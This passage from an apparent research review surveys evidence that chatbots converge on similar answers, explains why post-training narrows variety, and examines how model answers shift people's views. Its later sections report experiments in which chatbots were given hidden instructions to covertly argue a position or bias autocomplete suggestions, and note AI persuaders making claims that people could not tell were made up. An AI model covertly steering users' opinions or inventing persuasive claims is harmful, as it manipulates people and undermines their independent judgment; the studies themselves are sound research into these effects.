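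It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not match to any common idea rose from 20% to around 40%, but those answers could contain either new ideas or odd phrasings of old ones. Nobody assessed the quality of the poet's metaphors. The experiment does show that users and companies can change the measured variety without retraining the models, which is enough to undermine the original conclusion.

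Jiang and colleagues have since reworded their paper, without changing the measurements or the name "Artificial Hivemind". The caption of its well-known picture now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and they now describe the similarity of random pairs as "not a matched baseline". They also now call sampling methods and similar measures an important part of the solution, alongside training.

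### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had already collected the human answers that the hivemind debate lacked, though for simpler tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork. Another asked for a chain of words, each prompted by the one before, and the last asked for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. The models were about as original as the people when judged one at a time. As a group, they were much more alike:

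| Average cosine similarity between answers from | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Chain of words | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 |

These scores cannot be compared with the hivemind study's 0.8, because Wenger and Kenett used a different embedding model on different kinds of text. The important result is the gap between the columns, which a shared topic cannot explain because both groups answered the same questions.

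Phrasing could explain part of the gap between models and people. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, such as "paperweight", the similarities fell to 0.292 for models and 0.150 for people, which left about half the original gap. Telling the models to be bold and promising them 200 dollars for the highest score also made their answers less alike, but their similarity on the uses test was still 0.424. If some of the online participants secretly used chatbots, people's answers would have looked more alike, so the true gap may be larger.

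On a longer list of objects, answers from five versions of Meta's Llama were no more alike, on average, than answers from the seven models from different companies. For this task at least, a student who switched to another company's chatbot would get little more variety than one who switched to a different model from the same company.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided vectors by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when told simply to pick a word.

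The 87 models from major laboratories were at least as uniform as the whole set, so obscure or outdated models were not responsible for the uniformity. When Parikh dropped the one-word limit, oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies, so the limit was not responsible either, at least where there was a clear favourite. The less common answers were also alike. When models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

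For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of the first example that people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Oak was the first tree for only 31% of people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in 3 of 828 model answers. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for people.

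The comparison is imperfect. The people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to choose one. A more varied human sample would probably widen the gap, but asking people for a single answer might narrow it if they picked the most typical tree.

Parikh also found that models often gave the same answer even when asked for an unusual one. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain version, but 44% of the answers were durian. People who all ask their chatbots for an unconventional view of AI may likewise get the same one.

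Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. That is fair for trees and tools, but the census results suggest it may not hold for harder questions. Answers were most uniform in categories with one obvious example, such as the Sahara for deserts (99%). For a virtue, the most common answer was honesty, with only 23%. An open question about AI policy may also have no obvious answer.

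*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) comes somewhat closer to such questions. The researchers asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical answers to 25 questions of judgment, such as how many hours a 12-year-old may reasonably be left home alone and how many weeks late a building project may reasonably be. The models' answers usually fell within the human range but varied less than people's did. A few eccentric people cannot account for the difference, because the researchers removed extreme answers from both groups. The extinction estimates show a similar pattern.

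### The range of claims, and whether it is growing

A long answer about nuclear weapons or the Falklands War contains dozens of factual claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied those claims are. The team, led from the University of Copenhagen, asked 27 models about 155 topics, wording the request 200 ways for each topic. A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. The team counted two claims as the same if each implied the other.

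Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims for each model on each topic. Because a larger sample turns up more rare claims, they first trimmed the samples so that each covered about the same estimated proportion of what the model would ever say. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic.

GPT-5 had the widest range of any model, with an average effective number of 2,621 claims. The web pages had 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as "18.7 per cent less varied", but the drop from 3,110 to 2,621 is about 16%. The typical model had a much narrower range than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues estimate an average of about 940 for models answering from memory and about 1,600 for models given search results. The web figure is probably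 too low as well, because the trimming method could not fully correct for how incompletely 40 pages cover a topic.

A higher number is not always better, because the method counts false claims along with true ones, so a model that invents facts would score well. Small models scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues attribute this to large models memorizing more, though more frequent errors in small models could have the same effect. The comparison also covers the claims many users would see in total. One person who reads a single web page may well see fewer claims than one who reads a single chatbot answer.

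The study's most hopeful finding is that the range of claims generally grew across models released between late 2022 and 2025, in every family except Qwen. The largest gains came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, however, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that the variety of creative answers fell significantly over three years of releases. They used the hivemind queries and the test of unusual uses.

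These results may be compatible, because Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims within each model, whereas the creativity study tested for convergence across models. Each model could learn to mention more facts about the Falklands War while all of them learned the same ones. The two studies also differ in their tasks and measures, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

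Other evidence on the trend is mixed. In the census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones, and Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing models of similar size. The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The extinction estimates in Kauk's study became more uniform, but they come from a single question.

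### How firm the findings are

The best-supported finding is that models from different companies resemble one another more than people do when they make short, simple choices. The two main studies behind it both found large gaps between models and people, and their weaknesses differ, so a flaw in one would not undermine the other. Wenger and Kenett gave people and models the same tests but relied on cosine similarity. Parikh's method doesn't need vectors, but his human data are less closely matched to the model data.

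The similarity among a single model's longer answers is also real, in that two teams using different models measured nearly the same amount. It is still uncertain how much of it reflects repeated ideas rather than a shared topic and style, and this probably varies a great deal by subject, as it did between time and nature. Wenger and Kenett describe a study in which Moon, Green and Kushlev found that college essays by GPT models were more alike than people's essays and contributed fewer new ideas, but the study covers only one family of models and one kind of writing. It is also unclear whether models are becoming more alike.

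None of these experiments tested open-ended answers about AI's future. The nearest evidence comes from questions with numerical answers, where models vary less than people do. But a chatbot would usually answer the aide with an essay, and essays that closely resemble each other can each cover several positions. The census allowed only one word per answer, so an answer of "oak" left out every other tree. If every chatbot gave the aide, the student and the researcher the same account of five competing views, the replies would score close to 1 for similarity, but all three readers might still know of more views than they did before.

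## Why separately built models converge

Models from more than twenty laboratories nearly all answer "oak" when asked to name a tree, though probably no laboratory intended this. Researchers have several explanations for this kind of agreement. The models may have learned from the same web text, or from one another's answers. Raters at every company may reward the same familiar answers, and companies may adopt similar rules for contested topics. Or the models may agree because the evidence favors one answer.

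These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If web text is the cause, base models should already lean towards the same answers. If ratings are the cause, most of the agreement should appear during post-training.

### Shared web text

In their study of what counts as legally reasonable, Patel and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data makes models alike. Many developers use text derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and nearly all train similar networks to predict the next token.

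Parikh checked whether base models share the assistants' preferences. For each category in the one-word census, he took the assistants' most common answers, about six of them, and looked up how probable each base model made them. The base models ranked the assistants' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone does not explain these preferences, since the favourite was the answer most frequent in written English in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more frequent than "carrot", yet assistants almost never name it as a vegetable.

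Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, showed that a base model can become as repetitive as an assistant without further training. When they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time, its answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same phrase, two other base models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common metaphor for nostalgia. Shared web text therefore seems to lead models to repeat some of the same metaphors and some different ones.

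The team then tested *supervised fine-tuning*, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The resulting model had a clear favourite for four of the five topics they tested, though it had seen no examples about any of them. Next they added a single metaphor for each topic:

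- If the metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- If it used the model's sixth choice, the image appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible image, such as "time is a sandwich", the model ignored it.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to a model. Commercial fine-tuning can involve millions of examples, so a phrase could easily be repeated that many times. Parikh also found an answer that seems to have come from fine-tuning. When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time.

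Base models are also an imperfect record of human writing, because recent ones were trained on web text that already contains chatbots' answers. Some of their preferences may therefore come from earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar about Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge, but they did not examine any model's original training text.

### Models trained on other models' answers

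Developers often use existing models to write fine-tuning examples, because hiring people to write them is slower and more expensive. A new model could then learn the answers those models give most often, and if its examples come from only a few models, it should give a narrower range of answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

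Two of the final versions went through the same stages with different data. The Think version first trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from that fine-tuned model and then trained on a broader set of examples, some from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks where a program could check the result. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base model's.

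| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred answers | −4 | −23 |
| Training on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

As expected, Think, which learned from two teachers, lost more variety early on. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, it lost 78% of the base model's variety. But Instruct ended up just as narrow, so its broader examples seem to have delayed the loss rather than prevented it. The two sets of examples also differed in format and subject, so the number of teachers may not explain the whole early difference.

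Both versions kept a varied vocabulary, and on stories Think's wording became more varied while its content became less varied. Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

A third group of versions skipped the imitation and preference stages and trained only on rewarded tasks. They kept 93% of the base model's variety but were much worse assistants. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. A model acting as judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think's and Instruct's.

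Fortier and colleagues also measured OLMo 3 stage by stage and found that the later stages narrowed its answers only modestly. This appears to conflict with the 23-point loss in the table, but much of the difference may come from the scales used. The base model's answers had an average dissimilarity of 0.32, and 23% of that is about 0.07, which would look modest on Fortier and colleagues' graphs.

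The teams disagree more seriously about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied examples would help much, because the base model already favours certain answers. The nearly equal endpoints of Think and Instruct support the second view. But post-training clearly can change which answers a model favours. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base and found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

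When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from reasoning before it answered, the variety of its answers did not recover. But Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning turned on. These results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model repeats itself, while Parikh measured how closely a model matches other models.

### How rewarding the average rating removes variety

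Training a model on ratings can narrow its answers even if the raters disagree and every answer is acceptable. Suppose a base model asked about the danger of AI answers "serious but uncertain" 60% of the time and "probably overstated" 40% of the time. Raters who compare the two prefer the first answer in 60% of cases.

Developers usually turn such comparisons into a score *r* for each answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard formula:

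P(raters prefer A) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A 60% preference for answer A means its score is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than B's score, r(B). If the model gives answer A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its average score is r(B) + 0.405*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so a model that maximizes its average score always gives answer A. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a majority of 51% would have the same effect.

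Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best achievable result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is then:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r ÷ β)

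In the example, the odds of A over B become 1.5 × 1.5^(1/β), which gives these shares:

| Penalty | Share of answer A |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| β = 0.1 | 98.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 77.1% |
| β = 1 | 69.2% |
| β = 10 | 61.0% |

A weak penalty keeps answer B possible, but few users would see it. Even at β = 1, answer A gets more than 60%, because the formula multiplies the raters' preference by the base model's own preference. In practice, a weak penalty may preserve even less variety than the table shows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal mixture exactly, training with a small β pushes it towards fewer and fewer answers.

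The same arithmetic may explain why rewards for checkable tasks reduced the variety of Olmo's answers comparatively little. Two correct answers earn the same reward, so maximizing it doesn't require the model to drop either.

This explains why one model repeats itself, but not why different models agree. If one company's raters preferred A by 51% and another's preferred B by 51%, the two models could give opposite answers every time. Models from different companies would agree only if their raters had similar tastes. The hivemind study offers some evidence of this. Parikh notes that it found reward models (programs that stand in for raters during training) give higher scores to the most common outputs.

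An earlier paper, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), tested the effect of preference training directly by comparing five pairs of small models, one of each pair with this training and one without. Each model simulated many individuals, who chose colours for 199 words and judged which animals or politicians were most alike. The models with preference training generally showed less *conceptual diversity*, meaning that their simulated individuals differed less in how they understood the same word.

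However, the loss averaged only 0.5 points on the colour test, where people scored 15.8 and no model came close, so most of the gap between models and people must have had another cause. Four of the five pairs also used ratings by AI models rather than people. In the remaining pair, the model without preference training gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out. A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence about human ratings. It found that training on human feedback made models generalize better and vary less.

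### Company rules and shared evidence

Companies also decide how their models should handle contested topics, and similar rules would produce similar replies. If such rules had a large effect, models should be unusually uniform on politics. Murthy and colleagues found a hint of this uniformity. People's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals, but the models' concepts generally did not. The researchers speculate that developers pay special attention to political concepts during training.

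That is only a guess, and the replies to policy questions that Pradhan and colleagues collected are some evidence against it. Grok took a side and argued for it, while Claude usually gave no verdict, so if company rules produced those habits, they made the models differ. A proper test would be to train copies of one base model under different companies' rules and compare their answers.

Models may also agree because they are right. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on six tasks with verifiable answers by separating the variety lost as wrong answers disappeared from the variety lost among correct ones. On one programming test, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct answers, so most of the loss came from the model making fewer mistakes. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

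Correctness can't explain why models agree on trees or on how many weeks late a building project may reasonably be. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked, so nobody can say how much of the agreement on them comes from models becoming more accurate. The AI researchers whose answers ranged from 0% to 70% presumably knew much of the same evidence, which suggests that people can know the evidence without arriving at 10%. Models might weigh that evidence more consistently than people do, or they might be repeating a typical number from their training text. Either would produce a cluster of similar estimates.

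### When models' answers become training text

The loop that Sourati and colleagues describe, from models to writers and back, could also spread views about AI. A columnist might base an article on a chatbot's answer about AI's danger, and other chatbots might find the article when they search the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that models' responses become less varied when they retrieve documents they wrote themselves, so the loop can operate without retraining. The paper also notes that AI-text detectors would miss an article like the columnist's, because a person wrote it. Writers who all rely on the top Google results create a similar loop, though articles cost more to produce that way.

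*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what such a loop could do to public knowledge. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution with rare but real knowledge in its tails. Each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a random sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, which covers only a little over half of the distribution, or do nothing. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they gradually learn which kind of sample earns them more. Public knowledge is a smoothed picture of the latest 100 samples. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and mistakes that picture for the full range of what there is to know.

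Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as samples from the full distribution, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The damage was much smaller if the AI covered most of the distribution or if people quickly noticed what they were missing. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the problem did not keep worsening.

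Some of these assumptions are realistic. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than doing research, and AI models' answers often cover a narrower range than people's or the web's. Nobody has yet observed a generation that mistakes the AI models' range for the full range. The assumption that the tails contain knowledge may not be true of the most extreme estimates of extinction risk.

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose a different route to the same outcome in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. In their model, AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less and general knowledge can decay. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is unlikely in this model if curiosity or professional norms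 keep people working things out for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another safeguard, from a simulation by Collins and colleagues, in which people could notice that an answer copied from an AI had failed and then learn for themselves. That safeguard would be weak for long-range forecasts about AI, because their errors take years to show.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* when a feedback loop between people and an AI would make a false belief permanent. In their model, each person repeatedly makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and also consults one AI, which learns only from its users. The people never talk to one another. The crucial assumption is that each side treats the other as an independent source. When the AI repeats what its users told it, the users count their own opinions as new evidence, and the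 AI then learns from their increased confidence.

Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. A unit of confidence that leaves the AI comes back as:

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, and Qiu and colleagues proved that in that case the group never settles on the truth. If the result is below 1, the group eventually settles on the truth. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause lock-in.

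That threshold is low for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users only if the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the number grows. If the AI instead averages its users' views, so that λ₁ is 1 divided by their number, the product is simply λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's confidence more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. Developers train models on users' preferences, and people may well treat chatbots as independent, but nobody has measured either kind of trust in a form that fits the formula.

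The team also used a small GPT model to simulate both 100 people and the authority they trusted. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged on an extreme view. But the team had instructed them how much to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. Over a year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend bent downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if each version had learned from its predecessors' users. Among the most active users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety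 after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know what caused the drops. The data also record what people chose to discuss with a chatbot, which can narrow without any change in what they believe.

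## How a model's answer moves one person's view

A policy aide who reads a chatbot's answer that the risk of human extinction from AI is 10% might move towards that figure in several ways. One is *anchoring*, in which the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. This can happen even when the number is irrelevant. The aide might also find the chatbot's arguments convincing, or accept a few suggested sentences while drafting a briefing and come to believe them. Good arguments can bring a group closer to the truth, but anchoring and accepting suggested sentences pull people towards an answer whether or not it is right.

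### What one shared answer does to a group

Psychologists who study advice often describe its effect as a weighted average:

new view = (1 − w) × own view + w × model's answer

Here w is the *weight on advice*, the fraction of the way a person moves towards the adviser's answer after seeing it. It is 0 if the person ignores the answer and 1 if they adopt it.

To see why one shared answer shrinks a group's spread to 1 − w of its original size, let μ be the group's average view and *a* the answer that everyone sees. Someone whose view was *x* now holds (1 − w)x + wa, and the group's new average is (1 − w)μ + wa. That person's new distance from the average is therefore:

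(1 − w)x + wa − (1 − w)μ − wa = (1 − w)(x − μ)

Everyone's distance from the average is multiplied by 1 − w, so the standard deviation is too. The table applies this, with w = 0.5, to the AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk from the 2023 survey. Those estimates had a standard deviation of 23 points.

| | Before | After seeing 10% | After seeing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the middle 90% | 0% | 5% | 30% |
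| Median | 5% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| Top of the middle 90% | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |

The spread of the researchers' views halves no matter which answer they see. A more accurate answer leaves their average view closer to the truth but doesn't change how much the spread narrows.

In practice, chatbots' answers differ slightly from one another, but this hardly affects the result. If answers have a standard deviation of about 6 points, the final spread is 11.9 points instead of 11.5. The number of people who ask matters much more. If a random half of the researchers had seen the 10% answer and the rest had seen nothing, the spread would have fallen only to about 18 points.

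In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured w in an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. The players forecast numbers for a city, such as applications to a grant programme, then saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. The experimenters fixed the recommendations in advance, but labelled each one as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

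On average, players moved 38% of the way towards the city's AI system, 41% towards the personal assistant and 44% towards the expert. A second method, which gives more influence to large disagreements, gave estimates of 65%, 55% and 55%, with wide margins of error. The second method is probably the better guide to a group's spread, because the standard deviation also depends most on people far from the average. Shifts that large would cut the researchers' standard deviation from 23 points to between 8 and 10.

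That is probably too high for people who have thought about AI for years, since the players had little reason to defend a first guess about grant applications. The players also gave the human expert about as much weight as the AI. Advice from chatbots could still narrow the range of views in a group more than advice from experts, because a thousand people who consulted a thousand experts would hear many different answers.

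### Who moves, and how sure they become

When a question has only two possible answers, people can either keep their answer or switch. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They switched about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

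In a randomized study by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. One group could then revise without seeing a model's answer. A second group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 before revising, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence.

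Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence more. Overconfidence, the gap between how often people thought they were right and how often they actually were, had been about 4 points. It grew by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 among those who also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence as well did not significantly improve accuracy.

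People with below-median confidence became 8.6 to 11.9 points more accurate, while those with above-median confidence barely changed. If views about AI work the same way, the simple formula misdescribes what happens to the group. The researchers who answered 0% or 70% may well be the confident ones. They would stay where they were while everyone else moved toward 10%, so the fall in the standard deviation would greatly understate how much everyone else's views had converged.

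A chatbot's answer could therefore make the aide more confident without good reason. When the models' stated confidence was only 80% to 90%, their answers did not improve people's accuracy but still raised overconfidence by at least 13 points.

### Whether it helps to answer first

People in all three of these experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so committing to a view first does not remove the advice's influence, though it may reduce it. Testing this would require showing some people the model's answer before they give their own and showing others the same answer afterward.

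In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people to estimate eight numbers, such as the length of the Mississippi River. Everyone read background information and saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, but half saw the number before the information and half saw it after. The researchers scored each estimate by dividing its distance from the misleading number by the true value's distance from that number. A score of 0 means the estimate matched the misleading number, and 1 means it was as far from that number as the true value was.

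People who saw the number first averaged 0.51, and those who read the information first averaged 0.68. Learning about the subject beforehand therefore seems to weaken an anchor. The size of the benefit is doubtful, because the paper reports a standardized effect of 0.52 while its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8. Reading background facts also differs from forming an estimate, and a chatbot's answer is more relevant than an arbitrary number.

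The advice that the student writing an essay should write down an estimate before asking a model is sensible but poorly tested. A proper test would need a different measure, since w can't be calculated for someone who had no view before seeing the answer. An experimenter could compare how widely final estimates varied among people who saw the model's answer first, people who saw it after writing down their own estimate, and people who never saw it.

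### Drift while writing

People who write with an AI assistant may not notice that they are getting advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw their sentences continued in grey text by a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue for or against social media.

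Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people accepted every suggestion, and the average participant wrote 63% of their sentences without using any. In a survey straight after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant considered social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

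Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardized testing moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. The suggestions also moved opinions more than reading the same arguments as a list before writing did, so new information can't fully explain the effect.

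The second experiment measured opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, and Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on all of these co-writing experiments, as saying that "nothing helped". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports more success with a general warning, but its participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an argument they can see coming than an AI's suggested ending to their own sentence. Neither co-writing study tested whether the shift lasted.

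Both studies reported average shifts in opinion, which are not evidence that the range of views narrowed. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman also worries about the direction of opinion rather than its range, since swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. An assistant narrows the range only if it moves people who disagree with it more than people who already agree.

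A chatbot's wording can also carry over into a person's writing without any convergence between people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. Their advice echoed their own chatbot's messages, but the paper found no sign that people who had used the same model gave more similar advice.

### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can be very persuasive when they openly argue a case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including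 four world champions, moved them about 8 points more than the neutral chat.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Many of the people these arguments persuaded may therefore have been responding more to the number of claims than to their quality.

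When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop is less reassuring for someone like the aide, who may send the briefing the same afternoon.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The chatbot, built for the study, had web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single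 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale based on three questions, the covert arguments had a slight but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

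One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create openings. But the estimated effect on people who received a covert argument was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 with the open chatbot.

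Timing probably exaggerates the contrast, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. Among people whose covert chatbot had a chance to make its argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers warn against treating comparisons within this group as causal. In a separate test, users who talked with a chatbot instructed to praise social media shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

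So a chatbot's passing remarks about AI would probably do little to narrow the range of views, even if every company's chatbot made the same ones. How much views narrow depends on how many people ask about AI's future and stay to discuss the answer. The aide does ask, so in that respect the open conversation is the closer comparison, but an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to change the aide's mind. Without such instructions, the persuasive effect can disappear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people who got advice from a language model made the same donation decisions, on average, as people who got none.

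The chatbot argued against each person's own position, which pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. So the 21 points also don't measure the effect of giving everyone the same answer.

### How far this applies to views about AI

A model's answer may move people more on questions about AI's future than on most political questions, because many people have no settled view of extinction risk, and unsure people moved most in Sun and colleagues' experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who already knew the subject well moved less. The event involved no chatbot, and an audience that starts at 50% is not typical, but the result shows that one event can change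 such estimates a lot.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the closest experiment with chatbots, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, none of which had instructions to persuade. Half of the 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, such as which sources they should cite. A control group talked to the models about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversations.

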